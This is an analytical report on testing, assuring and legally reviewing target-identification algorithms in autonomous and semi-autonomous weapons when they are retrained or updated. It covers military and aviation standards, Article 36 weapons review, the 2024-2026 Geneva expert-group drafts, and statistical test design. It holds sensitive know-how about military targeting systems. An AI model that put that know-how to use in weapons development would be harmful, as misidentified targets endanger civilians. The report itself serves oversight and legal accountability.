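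MIL-STD-882E sets the amount of analysis software needs by combining the severity of the hazard with the degree of control the software has, because engineers cannot estimate software's failure probability as they do for hardware. For a catastrophic hazard under fully autonomous software, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test safety in depth. If the software only influences an operator's decision, they can omit the design and code analysis. The same classifier can therefore receive less scrutiny as a decision aid than inside an autonomous weapon, which makes sense only if the operator catches its mistakes.

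Analysing a neural network's code has limited value because its criteria for identifying targets are in its weights. Engineers could inspect every line of code and not discover that the network relied on grass to identify targets.

The standard requires engineers to manage risks throughout a system's life and to consider changes to its software, interfaces, users and missions. An engineer could treat a new theatre or a retrained model as a reason to reassess the hazard, but the standard does not require engineers to compare the old and new models image by image. The standard becomes binding when a contract or another rule, such as Directive 3000.09, calls for it.

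### Lessons from aviation

Civil aviation has strict numerical limits, but they apply to different failures. Regulators expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. The software standard, DO-178C, requires developers to trace each requirement to the code and to show that their tests have exercised the code thoroughly. A neural network can meet the testing requirement after processing a handful of images, because nearly every image uses the same code.

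The engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to fill this gap. It was still a draft in 2025. It concentrates on models that developers train and then freeze before use, which excludes systems that learn during use. The update experiments also support freezing models before use.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which certifies aircraft, published guidance on machine learning in 2024. Under that guidance, developers should define the conditions in which a model will operate, collect data that represent those conditions completely, and keep the test data independent of the training data. Keeping them independent would rule out ATRNet-STAR's random division, which leaves near-duplicate images in both sets.

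Representative data are not always enough for a military system. If one vehicle type operates mostly on grass, a representative dataset will show it mostly on grass. Airport operators have little reason to change an airport's surroundings to deceive aircraft, but an enemy can move its vehicles to other terrain. Developers of military software therefore also need to deliberately include images of the vehicle on other terrain, even if it rarely operates there at the time.

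### How the documents compare

| Document | Criteria for choosing an algorithm | Data requirements | Test for spurious patterns | What triggers retesting | Regression test | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | None for the type of model | Sources that staff can audit | None named | Any change after initial operational testing, or a changed environment | Must check safety features; method left open | Binding in the Pentagon; senior review can be waived |
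| CDAO guidance and tools | Left to the programme | Tools can measure imbalance | Optional tools | Left to the programme | Possible with the same tools | Guidance |
| JSP 936 | Reliability and ethical risk | General duties | None named | Assurance throughout the system's life | None named | Binding in the UK ministry |
| IEEE white paper | Records the decisions people must make | General advice | None named | Decisions at later stages of life | None named | Guidance |
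| MIL-STD-882E | Severity and control set the depth of analysis | None specific to training data | None named | Changes to software, users or missions | No comparison image by image | Binding where a contract or rule invokes it |
| Aviation guidance and draft standard | Suitability for defined conditions | Complete, representative and independent | No background control | Changes to the model or its conditions | Repeat verification of what a change affects | Civil; joint standard still a draft in 2025 |

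None of these documents sets a minimum accuracy for identifying military targets, a maximum rate of negative flips, or a limit on how well an algorithm may score with the target removed. None requires any background control. An algorithm like those that identified MSTAR vehicles from the ground around them could satisfy the wording of most of these documents, unless the programme's own tests exposed the fault.

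Requiring a single accuracy figure for all weapons would probably do more harm than good. Developers could meet it by choosing easy test images, and it would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. Rules about which results to report avoid these problems. An armed force could require every candidate algorithm to be tested on images with the vehicle removed, and every update to be compared with the version it replaces on each type of target. It could also have someone outside the programme set the pass marks before the tests begin.

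## Legal review of a weapon whose algorithm changes

A weapon can satisfy a force's own testing rules and still break international law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review whether a new weapon is legal before they field it. This review works best if the weapon does not change afterward. A target-identification algorithm may change many times, so someone has to decide which changes require another legal review.

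### What Article 36 requires

When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. "Means" covers equipment and "method" the way a force uses it. Because the duty extends to acquisition, a state that buys a weapon abroad must review it even if the seller already has.

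Each state reviews its own weapons. Article 36 creates no international inspectorate, prescribes no procedure and does not oblige states to publish the results. Military or government lawyers usually carry out the review, and they depend on engineers to tell them what an algorithm does. They can approve a weapon with conditions, for example for use against ships at sea but not against vehicles in a city.

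Procurement is a good time to arrange for legal reviewers to be told about later changes to the algorithm. A research briefing listed by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, describes procurement as the phase in which states carry out legal reviews and specify how people will interact with the machine. A contract can require the supplier to tell the reviewers before changing the model.

Article 36 binds only parties to the Protocol, and the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are not among them. The United States nevertheless requires legal reviews under its own directive. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which met in Geneva from 2024 to 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, discussed the position of states outside the Protocol. The best record of its last debates is *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*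 (2026), a set of unofficial transcripts produced by speech-recognition software. In them, Ukraine observes that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures while some parties have none, and calls review "an emerging standard of international law". Türkiye did not accept this. In a later United Nations transcript, it says that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations, and that agreeing to the group's text does not mean accepting it as customary law, which would bind states whatever treaties they had joined.

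### Why identification errors matter in law

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective is indiscriminate, and a reviewer must reject it. When a weapon finds its own targets, what it attacks depends largely on its classifier, so the classifier's error rates are central evidence in the review.

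Some errors matter more than others. A weapon that misses a tank has failed militarily but has not endangered a civilian, whereas one that labels a bus as a tank may kill everyone on board. Suppose a tester shows two versions of an algorithm the same 1,000 tanks and 1,000 buses:

| | Tanks identified | Buses labelled as tanks | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed version | 850 | 10 | 92% |
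| Updated version | 900 | 40 | 93% |

The update raises overall accuracy by one percentage point but makes the algorithm four times as likely to mistake a bus for a tank. A lawyer who received only the overall accuracy figures would have no reason to object.

No treaty specifies how many such errors are acceptable, and the acceptable number depends on where the force uses the weapon. Sari points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that forces have so far used automated systems such as Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun, mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. An error rate that is tolerable there could be too high in city traffic.

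Identification also matters to the rules on precautions, which require people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and establishing which actual person or object the force will attack. When an operator sends a weapon to find any tank in an area, nobody has yet established which tank it will attack.

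Lawyers disagree about when a target must be verified. According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggests that the operator must complete the verification before launch. Sari argues that this is impossible when the weapon chooses among members of a category, and that the duty therefore continues until the weapon has identified a particular vehicle. The dispute also affects proportionality, the rule against attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, because a commander cannot weigh that harm against the value of an unverified target.

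Sari regards the classifier as carrying out part of the verification, so an update changes how the force performs a legal duty. The ICRC holds that the operator must know before launch how reliably the weapon will identify its targets, and test results for an old version are poor evidence of that. Both views therefore require evidence about the version that will be used.

### Four changes to an approved weapon

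Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon but does not define "new". Suppose lawyers have approved a drone that finds and attacks tanks in open country, and its developer then proposes one of four changes.

A security patch closes a gap in the drone's communications software. It does not change the weights, thresholds or image processing, so it should not affect identification. The developer can check this with a regression test. A patch that also replaced the code for resizing images would need closer examination.

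Retraining a network on the same classes changes its weights but not its design or the target list. Yan and colleagues found in experiments that this change alone can cause many negative flips.

Adding a new target class can change the legal question as well as the error rates. Adding the T-90 to a list that already includes the T-72 leaves the legal question the same, because both tanks are military objectives by nature. But if the developer adds pickup trucks because the enemy mounts guns on them, the software must tell an armed pickup from a farmer's. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature. That rule would keep pickups and buses off the list, however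 well the software performed in tests.

If an algorithm learns in the field, its weights change during a mission. Lawyers cannot examine the version that will choose the target, because it does not yet exist when they review the weapon.

### Which changes should go back to the lawyers?

Britain wants states to review changes that have a "material impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. It told the expert group that lawyers who review weapons are more familiar with materiality than with the alternative wording. Mozambique also preferred "material". The best argument for such a threshold is that if lawyers had to review every patch, they would have less time for the changes that could endanger civilians, and urgent repairs would have to wait for review.

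This rule works well for the patch and the new class, but applying it to retraining requires test results. It also requires a fixed point of comparison. If each of 12 monthly updates raises the share of buses that the software labels as tanks by 0.5 percentage points, no single update may look material, but the share rises by six points in a year. Testers should therefore compare each version with the one the lawyers approved, as well as with the one it replaces. A drone that learns in the field could change materially when no lawyer is available.

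A stricter rule would require a legal review of every change to target identification. Peru came close to this when it said that changes affecting identification, selection or engagement "may require a legal review" and asked the group to delete "as appropriate" from the paragraph. Mexico said it shared the concerns of Belgium and others about the word "substantial", which was then in the draft. None of them asked for a review of every retrained model, and Peru later spoke of "substantive modifications". But their objections point to the main weakness of any threshold, which is that the people who want an update usually judge first whether it needs a review, as they do under the US directive.

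The stricter rule would exempt the patch but require review of the other three changes. Most of the added work would come from retraining. A force that retrained 20 systems every month would need 240 reviews a year, and lawyers with that workload might approve them with little scrutiny. Delay can also harm civilians. If the approved version often mistakes ambulances for military trucks, it stays in use until the correction passes review.

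Lawyers could instead approve a range of changes in advance. They would fix the target list and operating conditions, and set limits for each type of object, such as the share of buses that the software may label as tanks. Later versions that passed the agreed tests would need no new review. The US Food and Drug Administration already lets medical device makers obtain similar approval for a described set of software changes before making them. Türkiye uses related reasoning in the expert group when it holds that a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters that a person has previously authorised, although it was discussing the weapon's actions rather than changes to its software.

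Approving a range of updates in advance is the best available rule for retraining. Officials would set the limits before anyone was under pressure to release a particular update, and a good correction could reach units as soon as it passed the agreed tests. But the limits protect civilians only if those tests cover varied terrain and testers add new images as the enemy adapts. A new target class would fall outside the limits and need its own review. Advance approval could cover learning in the field only if the drone could test itself adequately after every adjustment, even in new conditions.

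A ban on learning after review would remove the fourth problem. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the expert group's Chair, takes a step towards one. It asks states to ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. This is narrower than a ban, because a drone assigned to attack tanks in one valley for an hour could change how it recognises tanks while still obeying the limits on target type, area and time. In November 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the ICRC called for a prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons. That could cover many weapons that learn in use, depending on how states defined "unpredictable".

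The strongest argument for a ban is that a legal review means little if the algorithm changes itself after lawyers have examined it. However, a frozen weapon cannot adapt until the developer issues a new version, and its mistakes in the meantime can also endanger civilians. A ban does not settle when a retrained model needs a new review, so it would have to be combined with one of the other rules.

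| Change | Review material changes | Review every change to identification | Approve a range in advance | Forbid learning after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | No review | No review if identification is unaffected | Release if test results are unchanged | Permitted |
| Retraining on the same classes | Depends on test results | Review | Release if within the limits | Permitted if the developer does it; review left open |
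| New target class | Review | Review | Review | Permitted if the developer does it; review left open |
| Learning in the field | Review may come too late | Impractical after every adjustment | Only if the weapon can test itself adequately | Forbidden |

The most workable approach would be to approve retraining in advance, fully review each new target class and allow no learning in the field. Patches would need only a comparison of outputs. Lawyers could then concentrate on the changes that raise new legal questions, while testers checked the rest against limits the lawyers had helped to set.

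### Whether decision-support software needs a review

All of these rules are written for software that is part of a weapon. Sari argues that the law of weapons covers autonomous weapons because they apply force themselves, whereas decision-support systems do not. On that basis, software such as Maven would need no Article 36 review of its own. The expert group's draft is limited in a similar way, so it does not cover a program that produces a target list for staff to approve.

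The argument for review rests on the phrase "means or method of warfare", which covers more than weapons. A procedure in which software nominates targets and officers approve them is arguably a method. The case for review is strongest when officers approve targets quickly. If an officer spends 20 seconds on each target, as one of +972 Magazine's sources described, the software largely determines whom the army attacks. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias can turn people who make legal assessments into passive approvers.

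It is better to review the whole procedure than the software alone, because the same program is much more dangerous when staff do not check its results. The procedure includes the software, the evidence that officers see and the time they have to examine it. A change to any of these could then require another review. Cutting the time for checking a target from ten minutes to one might matter more than retraining the classifier.

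This reading is open to dispute, and a state that rejects it can update its target-listing software without a weapons review. The rules on distinction and precautions would still apply to each attack. Blanchard and Bruun say governments could respond by including decision support in the talks on autonomous weapons, starting a separate process for it, or taking no special approach. They recommend that states consider whether a separate process is needed.

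The Patriot system uses the same identification software whether an operator or the machine fires, so a review of the weapon should cover that software in both modes.

### What states agreed in Geneva

The expert group's task was to agree on elements that a future instrument might contain, and it had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The December 2025 draft said that states should review modifications with "a significant impact" on target identification, selection and engagement, or on a weapon's anticipated effects, to ensure that they complied with the law. By early September 2026 the threshold had become "substantial". According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair explained on 3 September that a revised draft used "material" throughout because terms like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous.

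"Material" may be more familiar to lawyers, but developers cannot use it to determine how many changed identifications are too many. Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security suggested a more useful addition, that the review should ensure "continued compliance" with international law. This would make it clearer that a weapon's first approval does not permanently settle its legality. Like Ukraine and Spain, they also defended the separate provision on modifications against delegations that wanted to delete it or merge it with the provision on new weapons.

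The debate over testing also concerned individual words. The December draft called for testing that included "realistic simulations" of operational use. The ICRC welcomed a July 2026 version that required testing in realistic and variable environments, and said that target identification had to be adequately predictable and reliable. When a later draft dropped "variable", the Utrecht and Asia-Pacific delegations objected that states could then test in too narrow a range of places. They proposed "representative and anticipated" environments instead. "Variable" matters more than "realistic" for an algorithm that may have learned the background, because testing in a single realistic place may not separate the vehicle from its usual terrain.

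Britain questioned whether simulations were always necessary, since a state might establish a weapon's performance by other means. It also thought the word "traceable" was unclear, and explained that engineers use it to mean being able to reconstruct a system's history, its data and the logic behind its outputs. The two research institutions proposed that states keep operational logs to review how a weapon had functioned. The log for a regularly updated weapon would need to record which version was running. Otherwise investigators could not tell whether a mistaken attack came from the algorithm that the lawyers had approved.

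States and campaigners also disagreed about how binding the language should be. The December draft said that states "should" conduct reviews, in addition to their legal obligations. In March, *Box IV* (2026), a statement from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, urged states to negotiate the text into a legally binding instrument. A September draft used "must" but tied it to each state's existing obligations. Türkiye put on record that the word created no new duties and that nothing in the report required states to share source code or training data. Other states may therefore be unable to check whether a review took place or what evidence the lawyers saw.

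The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its Chair later told a preparatory meeting recorded by the United Nations. Delegations edited the text until the last day, so the adopted wording may differ from the earlier drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down" but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiations on binding rules.

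On 21 November, the convention's Seventh Review Conference gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument on the subject and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules within a fairly short time and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. The conference's decision created no duty to test or review an update, and each state still decides whether a retrained classifier counts as a new weapon.

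## Which phase can catch which failure, and how it is verified

Lawyers and officials who must approve a retrained classifier depend on testers for evidence of how it behaves. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, says that how much testing is enough depends on urgency, risk and how predictable the system must be, among other things. Timing also matters, because a developer who learns late that a drone fails in towns may have to collect new images and start again. Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* describes the life cycle as a continuous cycle rather than a linear process.

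### Requirements

Before anyone has collected an image, a tester can spot a task that the sensor cannot support, such as telling tank types apart at a resolution of three metres. A tester can also spot a requirement that nobody will be able to verify. Suppose the force demands that the software label no more than 1% of buses as tanks. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

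(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Three hundred trials without an error support an upper limit of 1% on the error rate, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials. One error raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so 300 trials with one error support a limit of only 1.6%.

A good algorithm can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the rate the force allows, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without an error. At 0.1%, the chance rises to 74%. To be fairly sure of passing, a programme needs an algorithm far better than the requirement, or a longer test that tolerates a few errors. Officials should calculate these odds before they sign the contract.

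*Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022) lists questions for the developer to answer in writing, such as whether ordinary code could do the job, why the function needs so much autonomy, and whether an outside source will review the training and test data. The answers are this phase's main evidence, and an investigator can use them years later to see what people in the programme knew. The contract should also give testers access to the model and its training data. Without that access, they may be able to test only the complete system.

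A requirements review misses any operating condition that nobody thought to list, and it can miss whole programmes. Porter, McAnally and colleagues recount in *Trustworthy Autonomy* (2020) that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center once asked acquisition programmes whether they involved AI. None responded, although the centre itself counted several hundred that involved AI.

### Data collection

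A developer can first spot a spurious pattern in the training images, before training a model, if someone has recorded each image's terrain, weather and viewing angle. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) mentions one measure, combinatorial coverage, which is the share of possible combinations of conditions that a dataset contains. In ATRNet-STAR's new-scene division, the training images show all 40 vehicle types on sandstone but only 11 on bare soil, so they cover 51 of 80 combinations of type and ground, or 64%. They cover none of the combinations in the test images, which come from three other scenes.

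One image is enough to cover a combination, so coverage does not measure balance. In the earlier example, where 95% of each vehicle type stood on its usual ground, coverage would be 100% and terrain would still be the stronger cue. Developers therefore also need a measure of how strongly terrain predicts the label, such as mutual information.

Simulated images need a separate check. Nagy describes unrealistic background noise in synthetic data as a main cause of poor performance after deployment. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests principal components analysis, which finds the main ways a set of images varies. If the real and simulated images vary in very different ways, the simulation probably has a flaw.

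Testers should also set aside their own images at this point. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI, requires an independent test set that developers never see. This set must share no examples with the other data sets and must include some that are unlike the training data. These rules stop developers from tuning an algorithm to the test, but they do not make the trials independent of one another.

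Video shows why. Ten seconds at 30 frames a second gives 300 frames, which would seem to support a 1% limit. But if the software names the vehicle correctly in one frame, it will almost certainly do so in the next, because the vehicle, the ground and the light have hardly changed. A rough correction is

effective number of trials = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of frames, m the number in each clip and ρ the correlation between errors within a clip. For ten clips of 300 frames and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 frames are worth about 20 trials, and the bound is about 15% instead of 0.1%. If the software makes no errors, the test gives no estimate of ρ, so it is safer to count each clip as one trial. Ten clean clips support a limit of only about 26%.

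Radar views from neighbouring directions, which Shaya calls near-duplicates, have the same problem because they show mostly the same reflecting points on the same patch of ground. Testers should divide images by vehicle and place, so that all views of one vehicle at one site stay on the same side of the split.

The evidence from this phase is a data card, which records where the images came from and how the team labelled and processed them. The card cannot reveal a background difference that nobody recorded or terrain the enemy has not yet used.

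### Selection and training

Once training begins, testers can detect a weak base algorithm from its errors on the training images, and memorisation from a much lower score on new images. They can also run background controls at this stage.

Repeated training runs reveal underspecification. The Department of Defense manual tells testers to allow for the possibility that the same training data will yield different models. An approval should therefore apply to a single set of weights. If the developer repeats the same training process, the result is a new model that needs its own test.

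When a developer tests many algorithms and picks the best, the chosen one may have passed by luck. An algorithm with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. If a developer tries 20 such algorithms and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A clean record is then not good evidence that the chosen algorithm's error rate is below 1%. The developer should choose with one set of images, and testers should use the withheld set only on the chosen algorithm.

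This phase produces a model card, which lists the model's test results, intended uses and known limits, and ideally a log of every candidate and run. Neither can provide much evidence about conditions missing from the data.

### Developmental test

Engineers now test the chosen model against its specification, including under conditions that the training images lacked. This is the first phase in which they can measure distribution shift. If an aircraft is stable at 400 and 500 kilometres an hour, engineers can usually assume that it is stable at 450. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that machine learning has no comparable theory for filling the gaps between test points, so testers may need more points, spread more widely.

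The 3/n bound applies only to the mix of conditions tested. If 300 error-free trials include 30 in towns, the force can claim an error rate below 1% for that mix but only below about 10% for towns. If all 300 took place in the desert, they support no claim about towns.

Five kinds of terrain, four viewing heights and three kinds of weather make 60 combinations, so 300 trials of each would take 18,000 images per vehicle type. Combinatorial testing covers every pair of conditions instead of every full combination. Here that takes 20 well-chosen combinations, or 6,000 images, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide, such as snow in woodland seen from directly above.

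Joining the model to the rest of the system can cause new errors. Developers often compress a network or convert it to run on a drone's small processor. Under the manual, testers should consider the effects of these changes. They can run both versions on the same images and look for changed labels. Engineers usually integrate the model in steps, from simulation to laboratory hardware to prototypes, which helps them find the step at which a fault appears.

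The results belong in a report that gives the score for each vehicle type and condition and identifies the exact software version. Even a thorough report does not cover the people who will use the system.

### Operational test

Operators may trust the software too much or receive more alerts than they can check. These failures first become visible when typical users use the system among a realistic mixture of objects.

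As in the Maven example, that mixture matters because real targets are usually rare. Imagine an area with 1,000 objects, of which 10 are targets. The software detects 95% of the targets and raises false alarms on 5% of everything else:

| | Objects | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 10 | 9.5 |
| Other objects | 990 | 49.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 59 |

Only 9.5 of the 59 alerts, or 16%, are right. Overall accuracy is still 95%, because the software correctly ignores most of the other objects. In a developmental test with 500 targets and 500 other objects, 95% of the same software's alerts would have been right.

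Finding more targets would hardly raise the share of alerts that are right, which would be only 17% even with perfect detection. For 90% to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Showing that it had would take about 3,000 independent trials on objects that are not targets, with no false alarms. Testers should therefore report how many alerts are right at the proportion of targets the force expects, as well as how many targets the software finds.

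The manual also requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do and recognise when it behaves unexpectedly. Testers can measure this by planting known errors and counting how many the operators catch. The National Academies add that users will judge new software against what they had before, so testers should have some teams do the same task without the new software.

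The trial phase produces recordings of what the software showed and what each person did. But a trial may include few vehicles and no real enemy, and some failures are too dangerous to provoke.

### Fielding

Porter and colleagues propose a way to field systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. They compare it to the training of hospital doctors. The armed force using the system first allows only the least risky function, under supervision, while the system records what it would have done with riskier ones. A drone might point out vehicles to an operator and record which it would have attacked. If those recorded choices are good enough, the force allows the next function.

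New failures in this phase include units running the wrong version or using the system outside its tested limits. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls for procedures to verify that each unit has the correct configuration. The evidence is a log of versions, locations and modes.

Boardman and McNeish point out that operators cannot always supervise a system in real time, because an enemy may cut communications or there may be too many systems to watch. Commanders then have to set limits of place and time in advance, and supervision may not correct a mistake in those limits. A version log shows whether units kept to the limits, but not whether conditions within them have changed.

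### Monitoring

Drift is a distribution shift that happens while a system is in use. Drift detection usually means comparing recent images with the training images and raising an alarm when features such as brightness differ too much. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that this can require recording inputs and outputs that no single mission needs. Designers therefore have to plan for the recording equipment early, and Porter and colleagues recommend building it into the system.

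An alarm indicates that the images have changed, but the labels may still be correct. It is worse when the labels become wrong and no alarm sounds. In the terrain example, suppose the enemy moves most type A vehicles to sand and most type B vehicles to grass. Half the images still show grass and half still show each type, so a detector that monitors each feature separately finds no change. A model that has learned only terrain gives the same number of each label, with the same confidence as before, while its accuracy falls from 95% to 10%. To catch this failure, a detector would have to track vehicle shape and terrain together, or analysts would have to check a sample of labels.

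For viewing angle, a force can use Shaya's type-by-type check, which does not depend on the model's confidence. The check sends an image to an analyst if its viewing angle is far from the nearest angle in the library for any type the object could be. Suppose a drone views a vehicle at 60° and the library has tanks at that angle but lorries only at 15°. Even if the classifier labels the vehicle a tank with high confidence, the image goes to an analyst because of the 45° gap for lorries.

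Each force would have to set its own limit. Shaya's data come in steps of 15°, so they do not show how accuracy falls over smaller gaps. At a gap of 15°, his networks' accuracy ranged from 37% to 73%, depending on the angles. A strict limit could send analysts more images than they can handle. The rule also would not catch errors caused by a misleading background when the angle is familiar.

### Why the right answer is hard to find after a strike

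Monitoring works best when someone can establish the true identity of each object, which testers call ground truth. This can be difficult after a strike because the strike often destroys the details that would identify the vehicle, the site may be out of reach, and the drone may have moved on or been destroyed in the attack. An analyst who examines the wreck on video already knows how the software labeled the vehicle, which may bias the analyst toward agreeing with the label.

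The cases that analysts do check are also a biased sample. In the example with 1,000 objects, they might investigate the 59 alerts but not the 941 objects that the software did not flag. Missed targets would be so rare among those 941 that a sample would have to be large to be useful.

A force can get some labels more easily from its own vehicles, whose types and positions it knows. Testers can use these labels to check whether the software mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones, but they are of little use for checking how it classifies civilian lorries. Analysts can also use a second sensor or longer observation to establish what an object is before a strike, and save the answer for the testers.

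Some tests need no ground truth. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an image in a way that should not affect the answer, such as replacing the background, and checks whether the label changes. In differential testing, the tester runs separate models on the same image and treats disagreement as a warning. Neither method can prove an answer right; for example, two models that learned the same spurious pattern will make the same mistake.

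### Updates

An update can break functions that used to work, so testers repeat earlier tests and look for negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. They also need to know how the new version behaves in current conditions, which stored images may not represent.

Silent running can show whether a new model is better than the old one on live images. Both models process the images, but units see and act on only the old model's answers. Analysts then label a sample of the images on which the two disagree. Suppose the new model was right in 60 of 100 disagreements where only one model was right. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. A drone without enough computing power to run both models can record its images for comparison at base.

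Silent running misses mistakes that both versions share. It also cannot show how operators would react to the new labels, or where a drone would have flown next if it had acted on them.

In a staged release, a few units receive the new version before the rest. These units should work in different conditions, because a trial with three desert units will not reveal a failure in woodland. The force also needs a rule for when to stop the release. If the old version was wrong on 1% of labels and the new one is no worse, 300 checked labels should contain about three errors. The chance of eight or more is only about 1%, so eight is a reasonable point to stop. But if the new version's error rate were 3%, this rule would catch it only about two times in three.

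Rollback means returning to the previous version. The Department of Defense manual requires test organisations to support ways to revert to earlier versions or safer modes when performance is poor. The force has to keep the old weights with the matching thresholds, reference library and image-processing software, because the old model may behave differently with newer versions of these components. Rollback cannot undo a strike. If the enemy has changed its vehicles, the old version may also be unsafe, and requiring an analyst to approve every label may be the better fallback.

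When a force withdraws a system, it should check that no unit or connected program still relies on it, and it should keep the test records. The guidebook advises retaining data from the whole development history, and testers will need the images in it for regression tests on a successor model.

### The assurance case and what an update does to it

By this time a programme may have hundreds of test results, and whoever approves the system needs to know which result supports which conclusion. Kapusta and colleagues, most of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, recommend an assurance case, which is a structured argument that uses evidence to support a claim. The main claim is that the system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Developers divide this into smaller claims that they can test.

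An update does not invalidate the whole case. For a drone that attacks tanks, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | After retraining the classifier | After replacing the navigation software |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier does not depend on the background | Background controls | Repeat | Still valid |
| It labels fewer than 0.1% of buses as tanks | 3,000 clean, independent trials | Repeat | Still valid if the drone views vehicles from the same angles |
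| The drone stays inside its assigned area | Flight tests | Still valid | Repeat |
| Operators catch most wrong labels | Trials with planted errors | Repeat if the kinds of error have changed | Still valid |
| Units can restore the previous version | A rollback drill | Repeat | Repeat |

To use a table like this, the programme must record the software version and test conditions for every piece of evidence. Kapusta and colleagues treat retraining as a modification that the programme has to manage. They call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear.

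Their process does not set acceptable levels of performance or risk, so a well-organised argument can rest on weak evidence. For example, a developer could cite 300 frames from one video to support a 1% limit. Developers also have a reason to look for evidence that supports their claims. A reviewer from outside the programme should try to disprove each claim, starting by checking whether the trials were independent and what conditions they covered.

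### Early analysis or late testing?

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, argue for analysing AI failures during design. Their method starts with a diagram of every point where information passes between the machine and a person. At each point, the analyst asks whether the output is accurate, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether a small change in the input would change the output, and how the system reports uncertainty. The analyst then traces what each failure would lead people to do.

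The worked example is an imaginary adviser for air traffic controllers. If its advice keeps changing or makes no sense, controllers may ignore it, or follow it without understanding it. The same questions apply to targeting software. If a label keeps switching between "tank" and "lorry" as a vehicle drives past, designers could require several frames to agree before the software raises an alert. That change is much easier to make during design than after the software is fielded.

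The example shows how the method works, but not that it prevents failures in practice. Early analysis also depends on someone anticipating the right conditions, and Larwood and colleagues accept that validating a system's operating conditions is an open research question.

Late testing is useful because laboratory results may mislead. CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations. The Air Force's missile-recognition program performed well until its sensor and viewing angle changed, and a realistic trial is more likely than a laboratory test to include such a change by accident. But these trials are small. If a two-week trial includes 20 different vehicles and produces no errors, testers can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 14%. When the algorithm fails in a trial, several conditions have often changed at once, so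 testers may not be able to identify the cause.

Early work is more useful against spurious patterns, because fixing them requires collecting different images, which takes a long time. Late testing is better at revealing overtrust and unmanageable alerts, which depend on real users under pressure. A force should use early analysis to decide which images to collect and which tests to run, and should stop the release if an operational test fails, however good the earlier results were.

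| Phase | Failure that first becomes visible | Check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A task the sensor cannot support, or a limit nobody can verify | Resolution and sample-size calculations; early failure analysis | Written answers and testable limits |
| Data collection | Spurious links, missing conditions and near-duplicates | Coverage and balance measures; division by vehicle and place | Data card and a withheld test set |
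| Selection and training | Weak base algorithm, memorisation or underspecification | Training and test scores, background controls, repeated runs | Model card and log of all candidates |
| Developmental test | Errors under shifted conditions or after conversion | Separate tests for each type and condition; comparison of converted versions | Error bounds tied to a version and conditions |
| Operational test | Too many false alerts, or misplaced trust | Realistic mixture of objects; planted errors | Recordings of alerts and users' actions |
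| Fielding | Wrong version, or use outside tested limits | Configuration checks; supervised use of the least risky functions | Log of versions, places and modes |
| Monitoring | Drift, or gaps in the reference library | Drift detection, angle-gap referrals and sampled labels | Alarms, referrals and verified labels |
| Update | Negative flips and outdated evidence | Regression test, silent running and staged release | Comparison of versions, revised assurance case and rollback drill |
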